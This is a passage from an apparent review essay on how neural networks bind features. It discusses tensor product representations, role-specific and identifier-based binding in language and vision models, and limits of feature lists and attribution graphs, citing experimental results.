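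Smolensky's scheme belongs to an older dispute about the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a network could match a symbolic system, such as a grammar or a logic, only by implementing one, in which case the explanation would still lie in the symbols. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) describes the tensor product as an early answer to a challenge of this kind, and as probably the simplest of the many techniques that now exist. Exact unbinding gives Fodor and Pylyshyn some support, since a code from which every symbol can be recovered looks like an implementation of symbols. Smolensky holds that networks approximate symbolic systems and would match them exactly only in some limit.

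In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky (2026), support the second view with an experiment on the language model GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a sentence from the model's vector for its final full stop, and it got 71% of the sentences exactly right. When they gave it a tensor product approximation of the same vectors, it got 96%. They conclude that the model's vectors contain a noisy version of a clean symbolic structure. But the approximation is calculated from the words themselves, so some of the improvement may come from information that the model's vector has lost.

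### Subjects, verbs and objects in six models

Zhang and McCoy tested how well tensor products describe real activations. They began by training small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols. When they replaced each network's internal vector with a trained tensor product approximation, the networks still produced the right output 99.97% of the time.

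The language examples were sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". With 77 occupations as subject, 5 verbs and the same 77 occupations as object, there are 77 × 5 × 77 = 29,645 sentences, so one feature per sentence would take 29,645 features. Role-specific features, one for each word in each role, would total 77 + 5 + 77 = 159, about 186 times fewer.

Zhang and McCoy studied three embedding models and three language models. For the embedding models, they used the vector for the whole sentence. For the language models, they used the last layer's vector for the full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. Each approximation received only three role-filler pairs, such as actor as subject, see as verb and chef as object. It was trained to predict the model's vector from these pairs by adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to reduce the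 squared error.

They then turned the approximations into sparse autoencoders without further training. To build the latent for "actor as subject", they used the formula for undoing W, unbound the subject role and compared the result with the "actor" vector. These steps combine into a single direction and a constant, which is all the encoder needs for one latent. Repeating this for every word-role pair gives a dictionary of 159 latents.

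Zhang and McCoy compared these constructed autoencoders with two trained kinds. The unsupervised kind, a top-k autoencoder, keeps only the k strongest latents for each input. The supervised kind had 159 latents, each trained to respond to a particular role-filler pair.

The table shows results on sentences held back from training. R² is the share of the variation in the vectors that a method captures. The percentage is feature quality, the chance that a latent activates more strongly on a random sentence containing its pair than on a random sentence without it, so 50% is no better than guessing.

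| Model | Approximation, R² | Top-k autoencoder | Supervised autoencoder | Constructed autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (embedding) | 0.940 | 0.980, 72.5% | 0.968, 100.0% | 0.929, 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma (embedding) | 0.916 | 0.989, 92.6% | 0.987, 97.3% | 0.968, 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (embedding) | 0.900 | 0.979, 80.8% | 0.965, 99.4% | 0.916, 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B (language) | 0.705 | 0.971, 94.1% | 0.998, 99.8% | 0.993, 94.9% |
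| OLMo-2-13B (language) | 0.644 | 0.984, 94.0% | 0.989, 99.9% | 0.982, 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (language) | 0.742 | 0.990, 97.9% | 0.991, 99.5% | 0.985, 99.9% |

The constructed latents track their pairs almost as well as latents trained to do so, and slightly better in three of the models. So for these sentences, a list with entries like "actor as subject" is a workable description of the activations, and the list changes when the actor and the chef swap roles.

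The unsupervised result is less encouraging. The top-k dictionaries had 1,024 to 4,096 latents, with k from 8 to 128, although only three words vary in each sentence. Someone reading 128 active latents would have to work out which ones encode who sees whom. Zhang and McCoy also trained these autoencoders only on sentences from the template, which makes "actor as subject" far easier to find than it would be in a dictionary trained on ordinary text.

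For the language models, the constructed autoencoders capture 98% to 99% of the variation, although the approximations they are built from capture only 64% to 74%. Zhang and McCoy note that a pair is either present or absent in an approximation, while the strength of each latent can vary in an autoencoder. The constructed decoder is also designed to undo the encoder, so it can rebuild much of whatever lies in the span of its 159 directions. The high reconstruction scores are therefore weaker evidence for the three-pair description than the fit of the approximations.

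The last experiment tests whether the models use this structure. Zhang and McCoy gave the language models prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which should continue with "linguist", and a second prompt with "actor" in place of "linguist". They then calculated an activation to patch into the actor run by replacing the predicted contribution of "actor as subject" with that of "linguist as subject". Ordinary activation patching would instead copy the activation from the linguist run.

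They did this at each layer and at 14 token positions. The effects of the calculated patches on the answer correlated with those of the ordinary patches at 0.9998 in OLMo-2-13B, 0.99999 in Qwen3-8B and 0.99991 in GPT-OSS-20B. The calculated difference between two subjects is therefore nearly as good as the real one for changing the model's answer. But these patches only replace one subject with another and never swap the subject and the object, which is the change the binding critique is about.

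### What a good fit can prove

Zhang and McCoy chose the roles in advance, and all their sentences share one template, in which the subject is always the second word. A feature they label "actor as subject" could therefore equally represent "actor as second word". Passive sentences would distinguish the two, because in "the chef will be seen by the actor" the actor still does the seeing but comes last.

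McCoy and colleagues compared several kinds of role on more varied sentences, using the full-stop vectors of seven language models. Roles based on a word's position, counted from both ends of the sentence, fitted substantially better than grammatical roles. Grammar mattered more when they studied the vectors for all the words in GPT-OSS-20B while it rewrote sentences, for example into the passive. They designed pairs of edits that move an adjective between the same two word positions but different grammatical places. For example, one edit moves "popular" from the tutor to the librarian in "the dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", and its partner does so in "the dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". If the model tracked only word positions, the two edits would be interchangeable. Each edit worked on 94% to 100% of the sentences it was meant for, and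 on 0% to 61% of its partner's.

The size of the vectors is also a problem. Zhang and McCoy used filler vectors of 128 numbers for the embedding models and 256 for the language models, although there are only 82 fillers. They used role vectors of 4 numbers for 3 roles. McCoy and colleagues point out that if the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are fillers and roles, the approximation can learn an independent vector for every pair. If each filler and each role gets its own dimension, every pair has its own cell in the table, and W can turn each cell into any vector. The vectors for "actor as subject" and "actor as object" could then be completely unrelated.

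Zhang and McCoy deliberately chose role vectors with more dimensions than roles, since exact unbinding requires enough dimensions. But because of that choice and the long filler vectors, the good fit is no evidence of shared fillers. It does show that the subject, verb and object make largely separate contributions to the vector, and that these add up. That is enough to justify 159 features instead of 29,645. The autoencoder and patching results would also be the same if the 159 vectors had nothing in common.

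McCoy and colleagues confirmed this with a model whose structure they knew. They gave every pair of a letter and a position its own random vector, so that no two pairs shared any structure, and trained a decoder to copy sequences from the sums of these vectors. A tensor product approximation still worked well on pairs it had seen in training, but it failed completely on new pairs. When they built the vectors from shared fillers and roles, the approximation also worked on new pairs, so held-out pairs are needed to tell the two kinds of model apart.

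Zhang and McCoy ran such a test in an appendix. For the sequence networks, they left one symbol out of training at each of the six positions and tested the approximation on sequences containing those symbol-position pairs. The simplest networks still gave the right output every time, and the others 82% to 96% of the time. For sentences, they left out seven occupations as subjects and seven others as objects, and tested on the 5,145 sentences that contain at least one missing pair. R² was 0.935 to 0.960 on these sentences, compared with 0.962 to 0.988 on sentences without missing pairs.

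The small drop suggests shared structure, but the sentence test covers only the embedding models and measures only R². An approximation that gets the verb and the other noun right will capture much of the variation even if it is wrong about the missing pair. Zhang and McCoy do not report a baseline R² for an approximation that gets only those two words right, and they do not check whether a probe could identify the missing noun from the approximated vector.

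McCoy and colleagues provide a stricter test for language models, using lists of five words and sentences with two clauses. They left certain nouns out of certain positions and checked whether a decoder could reconstruct the exact text from the approximation. Without shared structure, the best strategy is to place all the familiar words and guess which of the n remaining words goes in which of the n remaining places. This succeeds once in n! attempts, or once in 120 with five new noun-position pairs. In the runs they used to tune the method on three language models, the approximations succeeded 86% to 90% of the time.

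They succeeded only after McCoy and colleagues added a penalty that makes the approximation use fewer dimensions. Without it, the success rate was 0%, as expected if the approximation had learned a separate vector for each pair. The results with the penalty are good evidence that a word's activations in different roles share something that a method can exploit. GPT-OSS-20B passed similar tests on five tasks in logic, coding and language, but did not clearly beat guessing on a sixth, arithmetic.

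McCoy and colleagues left these pairs out of the approximation's training but not out of the language model's. The tests therefore show that the model's code for familiar pairs is regular, not that the model can handle a word in a role that was absent from its training. Earlier research suggests that networks often can't. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that a network may develop a regular code only for the combinations in its training data. If so, role-specific features would explain sentences with familiar combinations better than sentences with new ones.

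The same researchers also made the kind of edit needed in the duck and capybara example, using GPT-OSS-20B. They subtracted a word's predicted contribution in one role and added its predicted contribution in another. After one such edit, the model treated "the economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were the polite ones. Edits that moved an adjective in this way succeeded 98% of the time, and edits that swapped two numbers in an arithmetic expression succeeded 97.8% of the time. The average over 31 kinds of edit, including some that only replaced a word, was 90.3%. The edits that moved or swapped words are better evidence that a model uses role-specific information than Zhang and McCoy's patches, because they keep the words the same and change only their places.

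### Two clauses in one vector

Role-specific features tie each word to a role but not to the other words in its clause. The sentences "the actor sees the chef, the nurse sees the pilot" and "the actor sees the pilot, the nurse sees the chef" therefore have the same features: "actor as subject", "nurse as subject", "see as verb", "chef as object" and "pilot as object". Their tensor product representations are also identical, because both sum the same outer products.

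Sentences with several clauses have the same ambiguity as the red circle and blue square, but with whole clauses in place of objects. If k clauses share a verb and every noun is different, there are k! ways to match the subjects with the objects, or 2 for two clauses, 6 for three and 24 for four. If the verbs differ too, there are (k!)² ways to match subjects, verbs and objects, or 36 for three clauses. Zhang and McCoy's template avoids the problem because each sentence has only one clause.

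One answer is to use more detailed roles, such as "subject of the first clause" and "subject of the second clause". McCoy and colleagues did this with six roles for sentences with two clauses joined by "and". In seven language models, they edited the vector at the full stop to replace one subject or object, and they trained a decoder to write out the sentence from that vector. The decoder produced the intended new sentence nearly as often as it reproduced unedited ones, so a single vector can record which subject and object belong to which clause.

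With Zhang and McCoy's vocabulary, this would take 159 features per clause, or 318 for two clauses. The total grows in proportion to the number of clauses, which is still far better than needing a feature for every combination. But each noun would have four echo features in a text with two clauses, and twenty in a text with ten.

Clauses inside other clauses need more elaborate roles. In "the actor believes that the nurse sees the pilot", the nurse is the subject of the clause that says what the actor believes. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) describes how tensor products can handle this. The representation of "the nurse sees the pilot" can be a filler, which the network binds to another role such as "what someone believes". The features then become ones such as "nurse as subject of what someone believes". With three roles at every level, a word could have up to 3 places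 at one level, 9 at two levels and 27 at three.

We can also define a role by the word's partner, such as "object of a clause whose subject is the actor". This removes the ambiguity as long as no subject appears twice. But it needs a feature for every pair of nouns, 77 × 77 = 5,929 here, which brings back the growth that role-specific features were supposed to avoid. McCoy and colleagues tried a similar scheme on lists of words, defining each word's role by the word before it. This scheme had 301 roles and fitted the language models' vectors much worse than one with 12 roles based on position.

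A network could also avoid the problem by keeping the two clauses in different tokens' vectors. The vector at the "chef" token would encode that the actor sees the chef, and the vector at the "pilot" token would encode that the nurse sees the pilot. Each vector then represents only one clause, so three roles are enough.

McCoy and colleagues' work on GPT-OSS-20B gives this idea partial support. They tested whether each token's vector is better described as containing only its own word or as also containing all the words before it. The second description fit better on all six tasks, so the model puts several bindings into one vector. They also replaced the model's vectors for the varying part of the prompt, at every layer, with approximations based on roles designed for each task. This changed the model's accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points.

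They also tried changing only the vectors of the word they wanted to edit. When they replaced one word with another, this worked almost as well as changing all the later tokens too, but it worked much less well when they moved a word into a different role. They conclude that a word's identity is mostly stored at its own token, while sentence structure is spread over many tokens. The feature list of any single token may therefore leave out part of the binding, however detailed its roles are.

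### The shared filler

Contrary to the critique, role-specific features let a feature list show who does what in a single clause. The list for "the actor sees the chef" differs from the list for "the chef sees the actor", and a person who knows the labels can work out who sees whom. But the list doesn't connect "actor as subject" to "actor as object". Those two entries are as separate as "actor as subject" and "pilot as object". The connection appears only in the labels, which a researcher supplied.

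Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) give an example of such a connection in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. They studied OthelloGPT, a small transformer that earlier researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes can recover the board state from its activations. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, hold a piece of the player about to move, or hold an opponent's piece, so there are 64 × 3 = 192 directions, one for each state of each square. This is a role-specific list in which squares are the roles and states are the fillers.

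Lee and colleagues trained a different probe that has one vector for each square, one vector for each of the three states, and a shared map from the activation to a table that binds the two. With 52 numbers per square and 2 per state, it reached 99% accuracy, the same as the separate probes, with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. But the separate probes have more parameters than they need. Only the differences between a square's three scores affect the prediction, so two directions per square are enough, which takes 65,536 parameters. The shared probe has about 14% fewer parameters than that, which is modest evidence of shared structure.

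The learned vectors provide some more evidence. A plot of the square vectors reproduced the order of the board's rows and columns, although the training included no information that the squares form a board. The state vectors separated empty from occupied squares along one axis, and the two players along another. Lee and colleagues also recovered the 192 separate directions from the parameters of a larger version of their probe, with 64 numbers per square. That version can fit any 192 directions, so the match shows only that the two descriptions are compatible, not that the network uses the factors.

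Lee and colleagues also used each kind of probe to change the model's record of the board, and the model's next moves then matched the altered board with almost no errors. The 192 directions are enough for a researcher who only wants to read or edit the board, but the list does not show that 64 of them stand for "empty", or that two of them concern the same square.

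## Binding carried by token position and identifiers

Another reply is that the critique wrongly treats a whole scene as one vector. A transformer keeps a vector for every token, so each token has its own feature list. If one token's list contains "red" and "circle" and another's contains "blue" and "square", a reader can see which colour goes with which shape, and the network needs no feature for red circles.

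### One list for each token

Suppose a vision transformer receives an image with a circle in its left patch and a square in its right patch.

| Scene | List at the left patch | List at the right patch |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle and blue square | red, circle | blue, square |
| Blue circle and red square | blue, circle | red, square |

Merging the lists in each row would give the same four features for both scenes, but the separate lists differ. The network still needs only one feature for each colour and each shape, and it can put "purple" and "triangle" in the same list even if it has never seen a purple triangle.

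Binding is easier in images than in text because each patch vector starts out with the content of its own small area. In the text "a red circle and a blue square", the tokens "red" and "circle" have separate vectors. An attention head has to copy "red", and not "blue", into the vector at "circle" before one feature list contains both "red" and "circle". That list shows which color the head copied but does not explain why.

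Relations between two things are harder to represent. In a picture of a duck on a capybara, the duck's patches could have the features "duck" and "on top", and the capybara's patches could have "capybara" and "underneath". Because "on top" and "underneath" apply to any animal, representing a thousand animals in either position takes 1,002 features, compared with 2,000 role-specific ones. But if the picture shows two such pairs, the features show which animals are on top, but not which animal each one is sitting on, unless there is also a link between tokens.

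### How much binding the patches keep

The measurements that Huang and colleagues made on vision transformers test whether separate vectors keep objects apart. They define binding information as the information that a representation Z contains about the object code O, the record of which objects are present:

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before anyone looks at Z, in bits, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Some of this information comes from the features alone. If nothing in the scene is yellow, for example, there can be no yellow circle. To remove that part, Huang and colleagues subtract the information that Z contains about the feature code F, the record of which colours and shapes are present:

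I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

The remaining uncertainty H(O | Z) cannot be calculated directly, so they train a probe to predict the objects one at a time, giving it the correct answers for the earlier ones. The probe's average error, measured in bits, cannot be lower than the true uncertainty, so a weak probe can make a representation appear to contain less binding information than it does. They therefore tried several kinds of probe.

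The 18 objects in each test image came from the 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes. The object code had 39.9 bits of uncertainty and the feature code had 7.0. The 32.9-bit difference is the information about which colours go with which shapes. The table shows how much of this information the probes recovered from the model DINOv2-Large.

| Vectors | Probe | Bits recovered, of 32.9 | Share |
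|---|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | Linear | 0.3 | 0.8% |
| Summary vector | Quadratic | 12.5 | 37.9% |
| Summary vector | Deep network | 13.9 | 42.4% |
| All patch vectors | Attention, then quadratic | 31.0 | 94.1% |

The attention probe has a learned query for each possible object. It compares the query with every patch vector, averages the vectors with weights that depend on how well each one matches, and applies a quadratic probe to the average. When the object was in the image, the largest weight almost always fell on its patch. So the probe detects a red circle by finding its patch and using the vector there, as the reply predicts.

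The summary vector probably does not have a separate direction for each of the 64 coloured shapes. If it had such conjunctive features, a linear probe should have been able to read many of them, but the probe recovered almost nothing. The binding information is in products of pairs of activation values.

These products have a regular structure. Huang and colleagues built a smaller quadratic probe with one matrix for each colour and one for each shape. It scores "red circle" by multiplying the summary vector by the "red" matrix and by the "circle" matrix, then taking the inner product of the two results. This probe had about a sixth as many parameters as the full quadratic probe and recovered only 2.4 fewer bits. A feature list with exact strengths could preserve this information, since the strengths and directions together determine the vector. But no entry would be labelled "red circle",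 and a reader would have to know which strengths to multiply.

Huang and colleagues prove that no layer can add binding information to its input, and the image already contains all of it. The 94.1% patch result therefore shows that the network preserved this information in a form that a fairly simple probe can read. It does not show that a patch vector has separate directions for "red" and "circle", because the last step of the probe is quadratic.

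Averaging the patches loses much of the advantage. When Huang and colleagues joined the summary vector to the average of all the patch vectors, DINOv2-Large reached 41.8% on images with seven colours and seven shapes. On rendered scenes of solid objects, the figure rose from 45.0% to 58.7% as they raised the camera so that fewer objects hid one another.

Binding information that a probe can decode may still go unused. Keeping objects in different vectors helps only if later layers read the right ones. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a vision-language model had to say what was in one cell of a puzzle grid. The model reported a triangle with an X inside, which combined parts of two neighbouring cells. It made far fewer such errors when the experimenters cut the grid into separate images.

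### Pointers and identifiers

Wattenberg and Viégas describe two ways to link tokens, both familiar from software. A pointer is a reference to a location. If pⱼ is the vector that encodes position j, and Aᵣ is a matrix for the relation r, then the token vector tᵢ becomes

tᵢ + Aᵣpⱼ

In "the duck is on the capybara", "duck" is the second word and "capybara" the sixth. Most language models process text from left to right, so the vector at "duck" cannot contain information about the capybara, but the vector at "capybara" could include a pointer that means "the thing at position 2 is on this". In the reversed sentence, the vector at "duck" would have that pointer instead. A reader could label such a feature, but would have to look up position 2 to learn which animal it refers to.

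An identifier works like a customer number that appears in two tables of a database. Two tokens belong together if the same part of their vectors matches:

A_id t₁ ≈ A_id t₂

Here A_id is a matrix that extracts only the identifier. A match shows that two tokens belong together, but not how. The duck and the capybara would have the same identifier whichever was on top, so each token would also need a feature for its role.

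Other relations may appear only when two vectors are compared. Wattenberg and Viégas cite research on BERT, an older language model, which found that after word vectors are multiplied by a fixed matrix, the squared distance between two of them approximates the number of steps between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree. Neither word's vector contains that number. They suggest training dictionaries on the differences between token vectors, which might produce features for relations.

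### Swapping identifiers in a language model

The evidence for identifiers in language models began with *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023). In its main task, a prompt might state that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then ask which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to connect Bob with Thailand. The pairings change from prompt to prompt, so the model cannot have memorised them in training.

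Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives each pair a number k and adds a vector for that number to both tokens:

name vector = f(name) + b(k)

country vector = g(country) + c(k)

The vectors b(k) and c(k) can differ, as long as later layers treat them as a match. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds Bob's k and then looks for the country with the same k.

They tested this on LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta. First they replaced the activations at one country's token, in every layer, with activations from another prompt, and held the rest of the context fixed. The model then paired the new country with the person previously paired with the old one. Next they altered the position encodings to swap the two names' positions. The answers hardly changed, which suggests the model was not simply matching words by position.

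In the strongest test, researchers changed the identifiers but kept the words. They estimated the difference between the second country's identifier and the first's by averaging activations over 500 samples. They then added this difference to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, and did the same for names. The table gives the model's accuracy, scored against the original text.

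| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' identifiers | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' identifiers | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.00 |

Accuracy fell to almost zero after the swaps because the model consistently gave the other person's city. If the swaps had only damaged the activations, accuracy would have fallen to about 0.5. Swapping both sets of identifiers restored the original pairs. The intervention leaves the words in place but reverses the pairs, and the answers reverse too. The probes on vision transformers could not provide this kind of evidence.

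Feng and Steinhardt also removed the difference between the two identifiers in LLaMA-13B and tried various replacements. Weighted sums of the original identifiers often worked, while random vectors did not. Accuracy was near 50% when the two replacements were close together and rose as they moved apart. The identifiers therefore seem to lie in a continuous region of activation space, where the model can distinguish two of them only if they are far enough apart.

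The same identifiers also worked in other tasks. On prompts with three people and three countries, erasing the identifiers reduced accuracy to 0.30, about chance. Restoring identifiers estimated from the same task raised accuracy to 0.88. Identifiers from a task about coloured shapes raised it to 0.71, and those from a task that lists all the names before all the countries raised it to 0.87. Identifiers from a task with biographies, in which the attributes were several tokens long, raised it to only 0.47.

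The swaps worked better in larger models, across two families of language models. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding. The token after each name also carried the name's identifier, so they had to change both tokens.

### Several signals at once

Those experiments used only two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used up to 20 groups of words and found that the order of the groups explains only part of how models retrieve an answer. They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

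Their method was to run a model on two texts and copy the activation at the last token from one run into the other. The text that received the activation was "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", with the question of what Tim loves. In the text that supplied it, Joe loved ale, Ann loved pie, Pete loved jam and Tim loved tea, and the question was about Ann. The copied activation could contain three kinds of signal, each of which leads to a different answer:

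- A positional signal means "the second group", because Ann came second in the text that supplied it. The answer is then "jam".
- A lexical signal means "the group with Ann in it", which gives "ale".
- A reflexive signal is a pointer to the answer itself, "pie", which the model can find again because Pete loves it.

The positional signal here is the group's number, not a token's position, so it is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's result that moving the tokens changed little.

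With 20 groups, the positional signal controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's behaviour, and many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the right one. The lexical and reflexive signals made up for much of the positional signal's weakness there. Which of the two mattered more depended on whether the answer came early or late in its group.

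This is again because models process text from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can include information about Tim, so the model can answer "What does Tim love?" by finding the token whose vector includes that information. The answer to "Who loves tea?" is at "Tim", but the model processed that token before it reached "tea", so the vector there can't include information about tea. The model has to recover a pointer to "Tim" before it can retrieve the answer.

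To check that the reflexive signal is a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied an activation from a text in which Ann loved cod into a text that never mentioned cod. The model did not answer "cod". It did answer "cod" when they copied the activation from one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word.

They combined the signals in a simple formula for the score of group i:

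score(i) = w · N(i; p, σ²) + u (if i = l) + v (if i = r)

The first term is a bell curve centred on the group p that the positional signal indicates, and it is wider for groups in the middle of the list. The other terms add a fixed amount to the group l that the lexical signal indicates and to the group r that the reflexive signal indicates. The weights u and v depend on where those groups are in the list. The predicted probabilities for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.95 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions based only on the group at position p scored 0.44, which was worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50).

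Real text may shift the balance between the signals. Filler sentences between the groups weakened the lexical signal and made the positional one more diffuse. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

This result is mixed for feature lists. The lexical signal is fairly easy to read, since a list at "tea" that includes "Tim" shows that the tea is connected with Tim. This signal is a version of the idea that things belong together when they share a vector. The positional signal would appear as an entry such as "second group", and the reflexive signal as an entry that refers to a token elsewhere in the text. A description that covers only one of these signals would leave out much of how the model finds its answers.

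### Identifiers in images

An object's location is a natural identifier in images. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B completes a partial caption, such as one that mentions all but one of the objects in an image. At the last token of the caption, the vectors in layers 19 and 20 clustered by the missing object's location. In layers 23 to 27, they clustered by its colour and shape. The model seems to work out where the object is before retrieving its colour and shape.

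The researchers then identified the attention heads responsible. Heads mostly in layers 18 to 21 computed the place, and heads mostly in layers 21 to 27 used it to fetch the features from the image patches. To test this, they showed the model four objects of different shapes and colours in a two-by-two grid and asked for the colour of one. They estimated how the vectors that the heads compare differ, on average, between two places, and used this difference to swap the places of two objects without changing the image. From layer 21 onwards, the swap made the model give the other object's colour, with 93% to 99% efficacy depending on the pair of places. It was much less effective in earlier layers.

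Assouel and colleagues also traced binding errors, which are common when objects share features, to failures of this mechanism. Spatial positions suit a feature list better than arbitrary numbers would, because a person can check a label such as "top left" against the image.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found that the signal for an object's place extends beyond the object. Their basic images showed three coloured squares in a row or column, and the model had to name the colour of the square on one side of another. Linear probes could read a square's place in the order from its own patches almost perfectly, but their outputs were also clear on the empty background, where they formed strips in line with each square.

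The researchers then swapped the left and right squares' vectors, using a second image chosen to change only the information about order and keep the colours the same. Swapping only the patches that contained the squares did not reliably change the answer, but when the swap included the background strips, the model switched to the colour on the opposite side. Reading the object's own patches would therefore reveal a correct "left" entry that has little influence on the answer by itself.

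Most of this signal came from the vision encoder, which processes the image before the language model receives it. When Cui and colleagues removed the order information from the encoder's output, accuracy dropped but stayed above chance. The language model had rebuilt some of the information in its middle layers, this time at the objects' own patches.

They also tested whether a stronger place signal would help on 2,687 photographs of everyday scenes. They added the probe directions to every image patch, using no information about where the objects were or which spatial direction the question concerned. Accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.82 for Qwen2-VL-2B and from 0.53 to 0.72 for Gemma-3-4B. Adding random directions gave 0.65 and 0.57. For these figures, they chose the strength of the added directions separately for each question, but the gains persisted when they chose it on other images.

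Directions learned from horizontal arrangements corrected 33% of the failures on vertical ones, almost as many as directions learned from vertical arrangements (35%). Cui and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared code for order. If so, "left" would be too narrow a name for one of these directions, although the probe's training labels suggest it.

### When networks develop identifiers

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". The tokens were arbitrary, and their pairings changed between sequences. After training, they swapped the identifiers and counted how often the network gave the other answer, which they call the flip rate.

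The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and at or near 100% with all the larger vocabularies. It fell to 44% when every token had appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute during training. Networks can apparently find other solutions when the data are simple or regular enough, so a network can perform well on a binding task without using identifiers.

Li and Webb also trained a network without attention, which joined all the token vectors into one long vector and passed it through ordinary layers. Its flip rate was 100%, the same as the transformer's. This doesn't necessarily undermine the claim that separate token vectors carry the binding, because the long vector began as one block per token and the network may have kept the blocks apart as it processed them. Li and Webb say it is still an open question how such a network implements the mechanism.

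### What a list can do with an identifier

Wattenberg and Viégas raise the main objection to using identifiers to defend feature lists. An identifier has no meaning of its own. It only has to match one token and differ from the others, so a network could use almost any set of well-separated vectors, and a different set for each text. Sparse autoencoders look for directions that recur across many texts, and linear probes need a label that stays the same, so both methods might find nothing. Even if a latent captured part of an identifier, it would not correspond to anything in the text that a person could name.

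The experiments partly resolve this. If LLaMA had chosen new identifiers at random for each prompt, Feng and Steinhardt's averages over hundreds of samples would have cancelled out, and using those averages to swap identifiers would have had no effect. The identifiers they found were stable enough to transfer between tasks, and later work links them to order.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, located the order signal in the vectors that attention heads compare. In prompts with nine objects in nine boxes, this signal usually took up two or three dimensions, and the lexical signal took up nine or ten. The vectors clustered by the order in which the boxes appeared, so a researcher could reasonably label a cluster "second pair". In Llama 3.1-8B, swapping both signals between two boxes moved most of the attention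 from one to the other, though some of the attention depended on factors the researchers had not identified.

But Lee and colleagues had to know what they were looking for. Their method compares cases where the order matches with cases where it doesn't, and they leave decomposition without such guidance to future work. A sparse autoencoder might also struggle if identifiers lie in a continuous region, as Feng and Steinhardt found, because there may be no separate direction for each one. It would probably divide the region into latents at arbitrary points. Models have trouble distinguishing identifiers that are close together, so crowding in so few dimensions could also explain why they confuse neighbouring groups in the middle of a long list.

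Even a perfect label leaves out the rule for combining entries across lists. Suppose the list at "Bob" contains "Bob" and "second pair", and the list at "Thailand" contains "Thailand" and "second pair". Anyone who knows that matching entries belong together can work out that Bob lives in Bangkok. But that rule describes what the attention heads do with the lists, and it is not in either list. Without it, "second pair" only describes word order.

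With the rule, the combination needs far fewer features. Two clauses of the kind that Zhang and McCoy used took 318 role-specific features. If every token contains only one word, the network needs 82 features for the words, three for the roles and two for the clauses, or 87 in total. Ten clauses would take 95, compared with 1,590. The list at "chef" might contain "chef", "object" and "first clause", and the list at "actor" might contain "actor", "subject" and "first clause". Adding the lists together would make it ambiguous again which word went with which role or clause.

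Real models do combine information about several things in one vector, at least at some tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that the last word of a group collects information about all the words in it. McCoy and colleagues found that the vector at the final full stop can contain enough information to reconstruct a whole sentence. Embedding models return a single vector for an entire text. Separate feature lists for each token cannot show the binding within any of these vectors, so it must be in the vector's own features or in something that a feature list does not describe.

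## Explaining attention by pairs of features

If networks bind words through matching entries in different tokens' lists, anyone who defends feature lists also has to explain attention in terms of features.

An attention head first computes how strongly each token attends to the tokens before it. It multiplies the attending token's vector by one matrix to get a query, and the vector of each token it could attend to by another matrix to get a key. The inner product of a query and a key is the query-key score for that pair of tokens. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1, which form the attention pattern. The head then copies information from each token in proportion to its share.

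### What attribution graphs left out

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a language model arrives at its output on one prompt. The researchers first train a transcoder to imitate the layers that process each token's vector separately. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. The graph's nodes are the transcoder's active latents, which Anthropic's researchers call features, along with the prompt's tokens, the possible next tokens and the transcoder's errors. Each edge gives the effect of one node on another, and the edges into a feature add up to its strength before a threshold is applied.

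This only works if effects are additive. Attention breaks that condition because a token's vector influences both what a head copies and which tokens it copies from. Ameisen and colleagues therefore froze attention by recording the attention patterns on the prompt and treating them as fixed numbers. The resulting graph shows what the heads copied from one token to another, but not why they attended to those tokens.

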